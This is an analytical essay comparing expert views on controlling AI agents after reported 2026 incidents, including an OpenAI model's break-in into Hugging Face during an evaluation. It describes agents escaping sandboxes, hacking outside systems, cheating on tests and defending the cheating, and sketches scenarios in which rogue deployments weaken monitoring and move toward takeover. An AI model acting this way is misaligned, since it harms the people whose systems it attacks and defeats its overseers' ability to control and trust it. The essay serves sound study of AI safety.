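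Many people asked why OpenAI had not cut its test machines off from every other network. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agrees in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that this would have made the escape much harder, but says it would also have been remarkably expensive, given how companies run such models. The precaution was well known, and OpenAI had a commercial reason not to take it. Vinge predicted in 1993 that competition would favour less restricted machines.

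The security reading matters for claim B because, if OpenAI had neglected basic precautions, precautions can't explain why nothing worse happened in July. Someone who accepts this reading has to attribute that mostly to the agents' limited ability or limited aims, as the pessimists do. The two sides disagree about how easily companies could put better precautions in place.

### An alignment failure that grows with capability

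Many AI safety researchers see the same incidents as a failure of alignment. Mowshowitz argues that better infrastructure will not be enough if models keep improving. He says companies must fix the training that produces this behaviour, but that nobody knows how to do so.

Mowshowitz cites evidence that cheating is common. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat on 7.8% of its tests and GPT-5.6 Sol on 12.6%, and that models defended their attempts more than half the time. The institute saw some cheating in every model it tested, so a hole in one company's sandbox can't be the whole explanation. After its models' earlier sandbox escapes, OpenAI had added monitoring that could pause a session and had trained its model to remember instructions better. Mowshowitz welcomed these measures but expected more capable models to find new ways round them.

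Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggests why training might cause models to cheat. In *reinforcement learning*, developers reward a model for good results. If the person or program judging the results makes mistakes, the model can earn the most reward by exploiting them. More training of this kind could then make a model more capable and more inclined to cheat.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, came away more worried. Cotra wrote in August that, compared with the known cheating cases of six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. The next step in Cotra's scenario is a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents that keeps running inside an AI company without permission. The group could weaken the company's monitoring, recruit newer models and gain influence as the company handed over more of its work.

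Cotra thought that the most advanced agents would probably be able to establish such a deployment within six months, by about February 2027, but did not predict a takeover by then. The "halfway" figure is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring the distance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had already described a pilot assessment of the risk of rogue deployments, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

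Neither Mowshowitz nor Cotra quite holds claim B. Both think the agents in July made little effort to hide from people, and Cotra thinks they could easily have been stealthier if they had focused on fooling human investigators instead of an automated grader. On this view, the goals the agents happened to have partly protected people. Such goals are a less reliable protection than limited ability, because a new round of training could change a model's goals without making it any more capable.

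Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, suggested that in the best case, a model without its usual restrictions had simply followed its instructions. Mowshowitz responded that nobody would accept this excuse from a person who robbed a bank after being told to make money.

*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) argues that the idea of a rogue AI contradicts itself, because it combines general intelligence with an inability to see that a plan has become absurd. People whose plans keep failing can ask whether those plans made sense. A chess program never notices that a game is pointless, and Archer and Suhendra think language models share this limitation. If so, agents that attack a company to pass an exam show the limits of their general intelligence.

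This describes the July agents rather well, since they spent days trying to fool a check that apparently didn't exist. But it offers little reassurance about containment, because a system could be unable to question its instructions and still be far better than its engineers at finding software faults. And a system that did reflect on its plans might not choose ones people would like.

### The position between the two camps

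Kapoor and Narayanan agree with security practitioners that OpenAI's protections were inadequate, and say that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. But they do not think companies can control AI agents just by applying thirty-year-old security methods. They argue that as agents improve, control will keep up only if people invest enough in it.

These experts want investment in researching better methods, turning existing research into tools that companies can use, and making organisational changes that ensure companies use them. They expect extra effort on control to achieve more than the same effort on alignment. They also want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do.

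Their September essay revises some of the views in *AI as Normal Technology*. They now say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model. They say they also underrated *jaggedness*, the unevenness of AI's abilities, and so underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

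The admission about precautions is the most damaging to their original argument. They had proposed keeping dangerous amounts of power away from capable systems, which works only if the companies running those systems do it. Liability and corporate governance standards are meant to give companies the motive they lack, but neither has been seriously tested on this problem yet.

Kapoor and Narayanan still defend what they call the continuity hypothesis. They point out that rogue behaviour became widely known while agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks, and that the public reacted fiercely. If this pattern continues, people will keep getting warnings early enough to act on them.

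Others doubt that the warnings will be so clear. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, also quoted by Mowshowitz, expected that for every AI break-in at another company, there would be many at the AI's own developer, where there is less pressure to disclose them. Cotra fears that later groups of agents will hide better and that companies could mask the problem without fixing it. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer, but that their ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. METR has also reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

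These critics are worried about *d*, the time until an alert in the race between escape and response. Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that slow detection is a good reason to spend more on detection. That seems right for agents like those of 2026, which wrote down what they were doing in plain language. But the incidents provide almost no evidence about whether more spending would make it possible to detect a far more capable agent that conceals its reasoning.

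### A proposal to limit the gap

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

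Most of the proposals so far would improve barriers, monitoring or response, but this one treats the capability gap itself as the danger. People who believe claim A could support it as a way to stay below the gap at which containment fails, and people who believe that safeguards can outweigh the gap could support it because it gives safeguards time to catch up. They would still disagree about the highest capability levels, where believers in claim A think no safeguards would be adequate.

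The limits need a way to measure the gap. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*).

Suppose a model gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8. The product is 1/16, so the perplexity is √16 = 4, as if the model had been choosing evenly among four words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity.

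Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that limits based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

The persuasion experiments show how the measure can miss capabilities, since different post-training made one version of GPT-4o more persuasive than another of about the same size. Gaming the measure could be as simple as making a model slightly worse at predicting the test passages and leaving its other abilities alone. The last objection may be the most serious. If a limit stops a company from improving a model's predictions, the company can still improve the model by rewarding results, which is the kind of training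 Yudkowsky blames for cheating.

Perplexity is also an awkward measure of the gap between AI and people. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues reported in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models of that time beat people at predicting the next piece of text, though few people would say those models were beyond human control. A limit based on perplexity would probably have to compare new models with older ones rather than with people.

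### What surveys can show

The experts above are a few people who write a lot about AI risk. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that they fell into two groups. One saw AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent, and the groups disagreed about how important AI safety is.

Most of Field's respondents (78%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

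The survey cannot establish that understanding the arguments makes people worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. The sample is also small. Even if Field had chosen the 111 respondents at random, the 78% would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

A larger survey shows how much the wording of a question matters. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. In one group, the median respondent gave a 5% probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Another group was asked how likely this outcome was to result from people being unable to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so it can't be more likely than the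 outcome overall. Many respondents probably didn't think their estimates through.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about the risk, to see whether careful discussion would bring experts closer together. The concerned group, all specialists in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent tournament records, put it at 0.12%. After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved much towards the other.

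The participants then looked for events before 2030 that ought to change their minds. One of the best candidates was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of twenty. The two groups expected fairly similar things in the near future and differed more about later on. The sceptics put the chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

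This helps to explain why the events of 2026 have not settled the argument. If people who disagree by a factor of more than a hundred expect similar things this decade, most of its events will fit both views. But the institute chose its participants for their disagreement, so the study can't show how many experts hold each view. All three surveys also predate the incidents.

People with direct experience of the systems don't necessarily give reliable estimates either. In May, METR criticized a survey in which Anthropic had asked its own staff how they used its models. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

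Expert opinion is most useful when the experts have information that others lack and a record of being right about similar things. METR's reviewers have some of that information, but nobody has a record of predicting loss of control, because it hasn't happened. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that a model with good scores on alignment tests may have learned to game them. Cotra therefore wants evidence about risk to be public, so that safety standards don't have to depend on the private judgement of a few people. This criticism also applies to METR's October review, because some of the examples that made the reviewers doubt Anthropic's monitoring are still secret.
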